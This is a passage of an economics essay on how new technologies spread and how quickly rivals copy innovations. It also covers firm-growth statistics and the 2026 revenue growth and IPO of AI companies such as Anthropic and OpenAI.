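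AI has improved a great deal since these surveys, so its use in late 2026 is probably higher on all three measures. The gaps between the measures will probably last longer than the specific figures. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity over a long period, because it is useful in many industries, leads to other inventions and makes research more efficient. They also warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

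### The dispute over how fast AI will spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow pattern to continue with AI. *AI as Normal Technology* separates new methods, such as the language model, from the products that companies build on them, and both from the later stages, in which people start to use the products and adapt to them. They hold that AI affects the world mainly through these later stages, so its effects would arrive slowly even if research on methods became arbitrarily fast.

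Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are hard to test for every situation, and mistakes can do serious harm. A tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators add further delay, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is right in many cases.

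The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the case for slow adoption is based on the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But these percentages count anyone who uses AI at all, and the survey of US adults shows that this can mean only a few hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that users' willingness to pay is also rising fast. This is a fair point about influence but a weaker one about output, because a brief consultation seldom replaces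 much of the work.

More importantly, the users that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. AI companies know how to use their own models, face little regulation and can start using a new one immediately. If AI speeds up their research enough, it could become far more capable before most hospitals adopt it. The group accepts that industry would adopt AI more slowly, particularly where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

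Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they expect AI's role in research to keep growing gradually, since AI developers already rely heavily on it. They also argue that much valuable knowledge comes only from trials in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because nobody could safely let them practice without limits. The AI Futures Project responds that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the obstacle is how much practice a machine needs, and future systems may need less. This response is more convincing for driving than for drug testing, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait to see how patients react.

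The history of diffusion supports Narayanan and Kapoor on hospitals and factories, where the risk of errors, old equipment and the need to reorganize resemble the obstacles earlier technologies faced. It has little bearing on software research inside an AI company, where the AI Futures Project expects the decisive acceleration. Slow effects also would not prove that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, argues that a transformation can take a long time and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

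### Makers, users and a newcomer that is both

A technology can take over a market quickly without making any one company dominant. Hybrids replaced nearly all other corn in the Corn Belt, but private seed companies and state experiment stations shared in developing and supplying them. A company's share of the market is the technology's share multiplied by the company's share of that technology, so a company that makes a quarter of the units of a technology with 80% of the market has 20% of the market. Sharing a technology openly can speed up its spread but lower the original maker's share. Henry Ford publicized the engineering of the moving assembly line, and other manufacturers adopted it widely in the 1920s.

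A newcomer that uses its technology itself, like Hanson's imaginary UberTool, doesn't have to wait for customers, so the diffusion studies don't establish a minimum time for its rise. But they show that even a willing user may need years to adopt a technology fully. Most of the railroads Mansfield studied took more than eight years to replace their locomotives after they had chosen diesel.

Software avoids that delay, because an AI company can run a new model in its existing data centers on the day the model finishes training. The delay returns when the company wants to produce steel, medicines or weapons. It can build its own plants, which takes time for construction and testing, or work through companies that already have them, which means selling to customers again.

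## How quickly rivals copy, and how much innovators keep

How long a newcomer's lead lasts depends on the imitation lag, the time between an innovator's success and a rival's comparable product or process. Economists have measured it mainly among American manufacturers by asking when firms learned of a competitor's work and how long they needed to match it.

### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast their technical information leaked. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, so they would probably hear of a three-year project well before it ended. Details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

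*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace ideas as they move between organizations, and measures their speed by the most common delay. Between firms, this delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than Mansfield's partly because a firm has to produce research of its own before it can cite anyone else's, which takes longer than hearing about an idea. Academic science spread fastest, as one would expect where researchers earn credit by publishing first.

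### What it takes to copy

In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation costs, using 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that legal copying cost on average about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long, counting everything from research to the start of sales.

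Suppose an innovator spends five years developing a product. A rival that starts copying it when it goes on sale, and works at the average pace, finishes three and a half years later. If a rival instead started 15 months into the innovator's project and also took three and a half years, it would finish at about the same time as the innovator. In practice it would be slower, because it would have no finished product to examine.

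Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, copying took either less than 40% of the original development time or more than 100% of it. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. This was often because the innovator's long experience with similar products had given it know-how that patents do not disclose and rivals could not easily get.

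Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) covered far more industries in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. In what is usually called the Yale survey, they asked 650 research executives how long a firm in their industry would typically need to duplicate a competitor's innovation and significantly affect the market. The table shows how many industries gave each median answer.

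| Innovation | Within 1 year | 1 to 3 years | More than 3 years | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product, no patent | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Typical process, no patent | 74 | 47 | 7 | 1 |
| Major product, no patent | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Major process, no patent | 22 | 84 | 19 | 4 |
| Major product, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |

In most industries, then, a major innovation gives its owner a lead of one to three years. The figures for processes are relevant to a firm like Hanson's UberTool, which keeps its tools to itself. Rivals can't buy a manufacturing process and take it apart, but the executives thought that copying one took only slightly longer than copying a product. They were giving opinions about typical cases, and assuming that the rival knows there is something to copy.

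If rivals take one to three years to copy an innovation, a project that doubles in size every week has more than enough time to become dominant, though a company that triples its sales every year may not.

### Faster entry over a century

Competitors used to take much longer to enter new markets. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long after the first sale of each of 46 major new products later competitors arrived. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and partly to larger markets. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of research on market pioneers, also concludes that rivals now seem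 to imitate and offer substitutes sooner than they once did.

A company can dominate for decades despite having several weak competitors, so a rival's entry does not necessarily end the leader's dominance. But there is some evidence that easy copying works against dominance. Mansfield found that industries in which firms could copy cheaply tended to be less concentrated, meaning that the largest firms held less of the market. He was surprised that the relationship was so close, because the data were limited and many other things affect concentration.

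### Patents, secrecy and lead time

Rivals legally copied 60% of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years by inventing around the patents. According to the firms, a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%. It delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the patented innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Drugs were the main exception, as patents typically raised the cost of copying them by about 30%. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because it is much easier to prove that two molecules are identical than that two complicated machines work in substantially the same way.

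The executives in the Yale survey trusted lead time, or being early, more than patents or secrecy. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it at 5.4 for protecting new products, compared with 4.3 for patents and 3.6 for secrecy. Sales and service efforts scored highest, at 5.6. For new processes, secrecy rose to 4.3 and patents fell to 3.5, but lead time scored highest.

Secrecy had become more important by 1994, according to the Carnegie Mellon survey of 1,478 research laboratories that year (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh 2000, *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*). On average, laboratories judged secrecy effective for just over half of their new products, about the same as lead time, while patents came last. Cohen and colleagues also compared large companies in 33 industries that both this survey and the Yale survey covered. Secrecy was among the top two ways to protect new products in none of these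 industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them in the later one. They could not explain the change. The wording of the new questionnaire does not seem to be the cause, because Japanese managers who answered identical questions rated secrecy lowest.

These surveys are less informative about small newcomers than about large firms. The Yale survey left out companies without publicly traded shares, and Levin and colleagues warn that patents may matter more to start-ups, which often cannot afford a large sales force. Cohen and colleagues found that lead time tends to work together with sales, service and manufacturing. A newcomer that is first with a better product but has no factories may therefore gain less than an established rival that follows it.

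### How much of the value innovators keep

An innovator can lead the market and still lose most of the value of its idea, because competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated the share that innovators keep as profit, called appropriation, for US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a Cafe Hayek blog post on the study, gives the figure as 2.2% of the total surplus, which is the value of innovations to society minus the cost of producing them.

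A simplified calculation shows how the share can be so small. Suppose an innovation saves society the same amount every year forever. The innovator at first keeps a fraction a of the saving, but imitation makes its profit shrink at a rate k. If people discount future money at a rate r, the innovator's part of the total present value is

share kept = a × r/(r + k)

With a at 10%, k at 0.20 and r at 0.05, the innovator keeps 2%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the formula separates two causes of a low share: the innovator never charges for most of the benefit, and the benefit outlasts the profit. With the same k and r, even an innovator that kept the whole saving at first would end up with only 20% of the total.

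Nordhaus used figures for the whole economy, which have the advantage of including failures and forgotten improvements. But profits rise and fall for many reasons, so he had to infer which part came from innovation. The total also includes advances that nobody tried to own, such as published science. The result depends heavily on how long the benefits last and how much people value future money. A few firms could also keep far more than the 2% average.

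Studies of individual innovations find that innovators keep a larger share of the gains. Mansfield and his coworkers estimated returns on 17 industrial innovations, most of them routine. The median yearly return was 25% for the firm and 56% for society. Two follow-up studies covered 20 innovations each. One found returns of 36% for the firm and 70% for society, and the other found 24% and 99%. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, reviews later work and puts companies' return on their research at 10 to 20% and society's at well over 40%.

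If private and social returns lasted equally long, these numbers would mean that innovators kept between a quarter and a half of the benefit. They probably kept less, because society goes on benefiting after the profits end. The estimates are also imprecise. In one study that Morck cites, the social return on machinery research ranged from 58 percentage points below the private return to 16 points above it, depending on the statistical method. In most of these studies, as in Nordhaus's, others get more of the value than innovators do, but his estimate that innovators keep 2% is at the low end of the evidence.

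Investors may not realize how little innovators keep. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's study, suggests that this mistake contributed to the bubble in technology shares around 2000. Morck argues that such bubbles can benefit society because they direct money to new technologies that would otherwise get too little.

A company could make 90% of all units sold and still keep only a small share of the value its invention creates, with most of the benefit going to customers. Keeping so little mainly limits how much of its own growth the company can pay for. By contrast, a company that uses its invention in secret can sell at the old market price and keep all of the cost savings until someone copies the invention or its own output pushes the price down.

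### Many small steps or a few large ones

A long delay before rivals copy an innovation matters little if the innovation is small, since they make other improvements in the meantime. Whether one project could leap far ahead depends on the lumpiness of progress, which is how much of it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. He compares this to the common expectation that wars naturally end with one empire ruling the world. Both outcomes are more likely if a single step can put one competitor far ahead.

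Hanson thinks such steps are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he cites three kinds of evidence. The most concrete is citations of research papers. Most citations go to papers that have few each, with a relatively small share going to the most-cited papers, and the pattern is much the same in every academic field. The broader literature on innovation also describes mostly small improvements with an occasional larger one. Finally, the performance of the best locomotive in service rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the overall gain. Hanson adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths progress further.

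He applies the same reasoning to AI. He considered AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, a real lump, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. In the same interview he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, but this does not refute his point about lumpiness, because many small steps in quick succession can also produce rapid progress.

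Citation counts make progress look more even than it is, because an idea worth a thousand times as much as another does not get a thousand times as many citations. Innovations vary widely in monetary value. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a known problem for their survey, and give the example of a firm that protects only a tenth of its innovations but gets 90% of the total value of all its innovations from that tenth.

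An economy can progress smoothly even when a small share of innovations accounts for most of the value. Suppose the best tenth of all innovations accounts for 90% of their value. A firm with 20 innovations would get 90% of the value from two of them, so its gains would come mostly in two jumps. An economy with 10,000 innovations would get 90% from a thousand, and if those were of similar size, each would contribute about 0.1% of the total.

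The result changes if the best innovations are just as unequal among themselves. Suppose the best tenth of the top tenth again accounts for 90% of that group's value, and so on. The best 1% then holds 81% of all value, the best 0.1% holds 73%, and the single best of the 10,000 holds 66%. Both patterns are consistent with a tenth of innovations holding 90% of the value. A takeover depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where there are few cases to study.

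Hanson's best argument against such an extreme distribution is that economic growth is steady, which it would not be if single inventions supplied most of it. Steady growth is good evidence that users gain from inventions gradually, but weaker evidence that no single invention is very large, because a very large one can raise growth smoothly if it takes decades to spread, as electric motors did. An inventor who could use the whole improvement at once would experience it as a jump.

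Hanson also makes an exception for changes in how innovation works, which he calls meta-innovation. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, lists four: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Each greatly increased the rate of innovation within a short time compared with what came before. He expects at least one more within about 150 years. An AI that speeds up research could be one, so the smoothness of ordinary innovation is not enough reason to dismiss the possibility. But Hanson notes that language, writing and computers also seemed plausible candidates, and they did not change the growth rate when they arrived.

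He also thinks that all four changes mainly improved how innovations spread, rather than how people or organisms created them. If that is right, a fifth change would tend to help imitators as well as innovators. He is least certain about the cause of the industrial change. One reader objected that natural selection and culture create new variations while copying old ones, so the creation of innovations is hard to separate from their spread.

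### Lags between AI models

AI companies have recently caught up with one another faster than most manufacturers in these studies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index as showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese and trailed the American models by some months.

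How much time a performance gap represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader's score rises by 10% a year, a gap of 2% is about ten weeks of progress, and if it rises by 40%, less than three weeks. Test scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum, which can make a follower look closer than it is. Abiri uses the figure to argue that no country can count on a lasting lead and that giving up safety rules for speed is therefore not worthwhile. The figure supports the first claim only for the period and tests it covers, and the gap could widen again.

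Rivals in AI can learn in most of the ways the Yale survey asked about. For new products, executives in the survey rated a firm's own research as the best way to learn about a competitor's technology, at 5.0 out of 7. Taking the product apart came next, at 4.8, while publications and hiring the innovator's researchers each scored about 4.1. AI laboratories work on similar problems, so a published result, or even a hint that an approach works, can spare a competitor months of failed experiments. Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them, the kind of knowledge Mansfield found hardest to copy.

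Distillation is the closest equivalent to taking a product apart. A company sends many questions to a rival's AI model and trains its own model on the answers. This can reproduce much of what the rival's model does without revealing how it was trained. The company needs access to the rival's model, and if it only imitates the answers, it has no obvious way to get ahead. If someone steals or leaks the model's trained parameters, whoever obtains them can match that model almost immediately.

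A shortage of computing power can delay rivals for a long time even when the method is public. A rival that knows how to train a model still needs chips, data centers and electricity, and more of them to run the model for customers or for its own research. Two companies with the same software could therefore grow at very different rates. Chips are easier to count than ideas, so competitors and governments can at least estimate this part of a company's lead.

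Secrecy can also delay copying. Two of the unpatented products in Mansfield's sample would have been quicker and cheaper to copy if they had been patented, because the application would have disclosed what the firm had kept secret. A training method is a process, and if a laboratory publishes nothing about it, rivals must rely on their own research and on the laboratory's former employees. Mansfield found that such details usually leaked within about a year, which suggests a limit to this strategy, although a year would be long enough for the rise that Hanson described.

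A company can go further and not release its best model. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers, and public comparisons, which cover only released models, understate the company's lead. But the company also gives up what customers would have paid for the model. It has to fund its growth from older products, investors who accept its word about what it has built, or whatever it can earn by using the model internally.

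## How fast companies grow, and the fastest on record

The history of other companies gives some idea of how fast a newcomer can grow and for how long. Statistics on whole populations of firms cover ordinary growth, but the evidence on explosive growth is mostly lists of record holders.

### Growth as a series of random steps

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under this hypothesis, now called Gibrat's law, a bakery with ten employees and a steelmaker with ten thousand can expect the same percentage growth next year. Each year multiplies a firm's size by some random factor, so the logarithm of its size is a sum of random steps:

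ln S_t = ln S₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t

Here S_t is the firm's size after t years, ε₁ is its logarithmic growth rate in the first year, and so on. If the yearly growth rates are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their sum has standard deviation σ√t. Firms that start at the same size therefore grow increasingly unequal, and a few become very large through luck alone. This makes the law a useful baseline, because a firm's success is evidence of something special about the firm only if luck alone was unlikely to produce it.

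The law describes large, established firms fairly well but fails for small and young ones. Small firms close more often than large firms, and those that survive grow faster. In *Who Creates Jobs?*, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013) used census records of nearly all private US employers to trace this difference in growth to age. They found no systematic link between size and growth among firms of the same age. Young firms tend either to grow quickly or to close.

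### How common extreme growth is

Large firms also grow more steadily than small ones, contrary to the simplest form of Gibrat's law. In *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (1996) studied all publicly traded US manufacturers from 1975 to 1991. They found that σ, the standard deviation of growth rates, falls roughly in proportion to S^(−0.15), where S is firm size. The growth of a firm a thousand times larger than another therefore varies about 2.8 times less. If the large firm were a bundle of a thousand independent small ones, its growth would vary about 32 times less, so the parts of a big company must tend to rise and fall together.

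Stanley and colleagues also found that growth rates do not follow a bell curve. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, a bell curve looks like an upside-down bowl. The actual distribution looked like a tent, with two nearly straight sides meeting at a peak. Statisticians call this a Laplace distribution, and in it the chance that a firm beats the average logarithmic growth rate by more than x is

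½ × e^(−√2·x/σ)

This probability falls much more slowly than it would under a bell curve. The table below assumes average growth of zero and a σ of 0.22, chosen for illustration. The last column applies the tent-shaped distribution to a firm a thousand times larger.

| Growth in one year | Bell curve | Tent | Tent, much larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 1 in 31 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 3,100 |
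| Doubling or more | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 570,000 |
| Tripling or more | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 880 million |

The two curves give nearly the same probability for a good year, but their probabilities for a spectacular one differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Someone who measured σ correctly but assumed a bell curve would think it practically impossible for a firm to triple in a year, yet a country with many thousands of such firms should see a few do so every year.

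Bottazzi and Secchi (2006), in *Explaining the distribution of firm growth rates*, showed how a tent-shaped distribution could arise. In their model, firms compete for a limited number of business opportunities, and each one a firm wins improves its chance of winning the next. These increasing returns concentrate the opportunities in a few firms. Fu, Pammolli and colleagues (2005) found in *The growth of business firms* that the extreme ends of the actual distribution are even fatter than a tent's. The last column of the table therefore probably exaggerates how rare such years are for large firms.

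Firm sizes are even more unequal than growth rates. *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2001) uses 1997 census data on about five and a half million US firms. The number of firms with at least s employees fell in proportion to s^(−1.06), so firms ten times as large were about 11 times as rare. This pattern held from the smallest firms to the largest. Random growth can produce it if small firms keep entering and others keep closing. Firm sizes alone do not show how long the largest firms took to reach their size.

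### Why luck is too slow

The median US firm with more than 10,000 employees was only about 75 years old, according to *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth* (Luttmer 2011). Luttmer showed that a firm that grew through many small, independent strokes of luck would need hundreds of years to become that large.

A rough calculation suggests that random yearly growth, equally volatile for all firms, cannot explain both how some firms become large and how stable they are afterward. Growing from one employee to 10,000 raises the natural logarithm of a firm's size by 9.2. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.1, total growth over 75 years has a standard deviation of about 0.87. The required increase is more than ten times that, so almost no firm would reach 10,000 employees. With a yearly standard deviation of 0.4, about one firm in 250 would, but companies the size of Walmart would then routinely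 gain or lose a third of their business in a year, which they do not.

Luttmer's solution is that some firms start with better ideas than others and grow much faster until the quality of their ideas falls back to the average. A firm that grew by 40% a year would go from one employee to 10,000 in 27 years. Economists who compare large firms today see no sign of this early burst of growth, because for most of those firms it ended long ago. A base rate taken from established companies therefore underestimates the growth of a newcomer with an unusually good idea, though even these bursts last years or decades, not months.

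Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021), in *The Nature of Firm Growth*, estimated that differences present from the start account for roughly 40% of the variation in size among twenty-year-old firms, and later events account for the rest. In US census data, the link between a firm's size at birth and its size many years later weakened at first and then leveled off. It would have kept fading toward zero if size depended only on later luck, so the leveling off suggests that firms differ in lasting ways. About half of all start-ups close within five years. The study also found that fast-growing start-ups had become less common since the mid-1980s, so a base rate from the 1970s could be too high for later firms.

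It is hard to tell from a few good years which companies will keep growing fast. In *Are High-Growth Firms One-Hit Wonders?*, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015) followed Swedish companies from 1997 to 2008 and found that the fastest growers in one three-year period were very unlikely to repeat it in the next. Alex Coad found in a 2007 study of French manufacturers that small firms that had just grown fast tended to do worse than average the year after, while large firms' growth was more likely to continue. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) studied listed US companies from 1951 to 1998 and found no more persistence in long-term profit growth than chance would produce. By luck alone, about one company in 32 would beat the median five years in a row, and investors would be tempted to think each of them was special.

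### The records up to 2025

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, searched for the fastest revenue growth in history to judge whether OpenAI could meet its forecasts. It found four US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from less than $1 billion a year to more than $10 billion within three years: Google, Uber, the natural gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. Growing that fast means more than doubling revenue each year, on average. Moderna was the fastest by far, going from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, but its revenue collapsed after the pandemic. Of the four, only Google has reached $100 billion a year.

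The next tenfold rise took every company longer.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average yearly growth for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 58% |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 39% |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 33% |
| Walmart | 9 | 29% |
| Google | 10 | 26% |

Epoch AI mostly limited its search to US companies, to hold market access and the supply of capital roughly constant, and left out growth that came mainly from mergers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the one foreign company that stood out. Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenues. It asked several AI models for candidates and checked some of their answers by hand, so it could have missed a faster company.

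The choice of thresholds also affects the ranking. Nvidia took eight years, but most of the rise came in the last two, when its revenue more than doubled each year from a base of about $28 billion. Google qualifies for the first list only when its revenue is adjusted for inflation. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* puts its 2005 revenue at about $6 billion, or roughly $10 billion in 2024 dollars. A fixed sum such as $100 billion also becomes easier to reach as the economy grows. Six of the seven US companies in the table reached it in the last fifteen years.

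Epoch AI also looked for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion, and found two besides Nvidia. The drug maker Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices jumped. Revenue at both companies leveled off and then shrank over the next two years.

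OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue for 2025 and projected $100 billion for 2028. No company on either list had done that in three years, so Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably wouldn't either. But it also noted that OpenAI was tripling its revenue every year at the time, and could still reach $100 billion in 2028 if its growth slowed somewhat.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic, a smaller rival of OpenAI founded by its former employees, broke the record. It makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses. AI companies usually report run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two companies' combined run-rate revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI. By August 2026 it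 had reached $105 billion.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that the company's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. About four months later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced a run rate of more than $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for OpenAI.

| 2026 | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI run rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 0.4 |
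| Early April | $30 billion | about $25 billion | 1.2 |
| End of July | $65 billion | about $40 billion | 1.6 |
| End of September | about $71 billion | about $50 billion | 1.4 |
| End of October | $81 billion | about $50 billion | 1.6 |

The ratio nearly quadrupled in seven months and then stopped rising. Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI in the first half of the year, more slowly in August and September, and faster again in October. A constant gap between their growth rates would have fit the first half of the year well, but not the second.

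Epoch AI had used such constant growth rates to predict when Anthropic's run rate would pass OpenAI's. Anthropic's had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI predicted the crossing for August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The data also contained weak signs that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year after July 2025, which would have delayed the crossing until December. Instead, Anthropic's growth sped up, and its run rate more than tripled in one quarter. You and Bye suggest that its coding agents, which write and test software on their own, had become good enough around the end of 2025 for demand to rise sharply.

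Investors raised their expectations about as fast. They valued Anthropic at $183 billion in late 2025, according to Fortune, and at $965 billion by the following spring, when it passed OpenAI's $852 billion, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in the largest initial public offering ever. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). These valuations reflect investors' guesses about all of Anthropic's future profits, not what it produces now.

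### What the revenue figures measure

Before the sale, US law required Anthropic to publish its accounts in a disclosure document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26. It added its third-quarter results on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a second amendment on November 10 gave the $81 billion run rate. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, compared with $1.382 billion a year earlier. This twelvefold rise is in actual revenue, so it does not depend on how the company defines its run rate.

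Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. If usage fees were $5 billion over 28 days and subscriptions brought in $1 billion a month, the run rate would be $65 billion plus $12 billion, or $77 billion. One busy month can raise the figure a lot. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, well below the $81 billion run rate that Anthropic reported a month after the quarter ended. Anthropic cautioned in the filing that the run rate is not a forecast, and that holidays and other changes in usage can move it sharply.

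OpenAI's figures are less certain because the company is private and most of the figures come from unnamed sources. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put it at about $50 billion both then and two months later. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue, which was $10 billion according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That comes to $40 billion a year, so a run rate of $70 billion would have required an enormous jump at the very end of the quarter.

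The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only the part that the provider passes on to it. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI and could have shifted the date when it overtook OpenAI by weeks or months. It probably doesn't explain the later gap, because OpenAI's method would have to exclude about 41% of Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue to bring it down to OpenAI's $10 billion.

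Run rates also can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's older records, which use full-year revenue. Anthropic's run rate reached $1 billion only around the end of 2024, so its revenue for that year was lower. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was about $33 billion. It therefore went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in two years, faster than Google or Uber but slower than Moderna. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 total will be about $50 billion. It would then need to grow only 12% a year to reach $100 billion by 2032 and beat the seven years that Tesla and Meta took.

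### Signs of slower growth

Anthropic warned in the filing that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its quarterly revenue had grown by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip in usage, and expected growth to pick up again. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also considers whether demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. Price competition played a smaller part. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters; without them,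 revenue would have grown by about 52%. Run rate rose 14% in October, which suggests that demand had not run out, but a single month is weak evidence.

OpenAI grew by almost 50% in one quarter, but in the next its run rate stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. According to insiders cited in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, customers were disappointed by its newest model, GPT-6.2, and did not increase their spending.

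Both companies have made commitments that depend on further growth. By November Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity to support its expansion, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The amount due by 2030 averages about $108 billion a year, more than its $81 billion run rate, so the company could fail if its revenue stops growing.

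### The comparison with world output

World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate of $105 billion in August was about 0.1% of that. You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion.

These percentages are too high as shares of the economy, because world output is a sum of value added. A firm's value added is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. If a bakery buys flour for $40 and sells bread for $100, it adds $60, and the miller and the farmer account for the other $40. Anthropic's largest purchase is computing power. Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing contracts alone in the third quarter. Subtracting that from its $17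 billion in revenue leaves about $12 billion, and subtracting its long-term computing contracts would reduce the figure further.

In another sense, revenue understates what AI contributes, since customers keep much of the benefit. Epoch AI cites one estimate that consumers gain about ten times what they pay. Its 2025 article also roughly calculates that AI companies could bring in $220 billion a year in revenue if AI made people 10% more productive at work they can do remotely, such work accounted for 20% of world output, and the companies collected 10% of the gain. The market had nearly reached that size by August 2026, so at least one of these guesses was probably too low.

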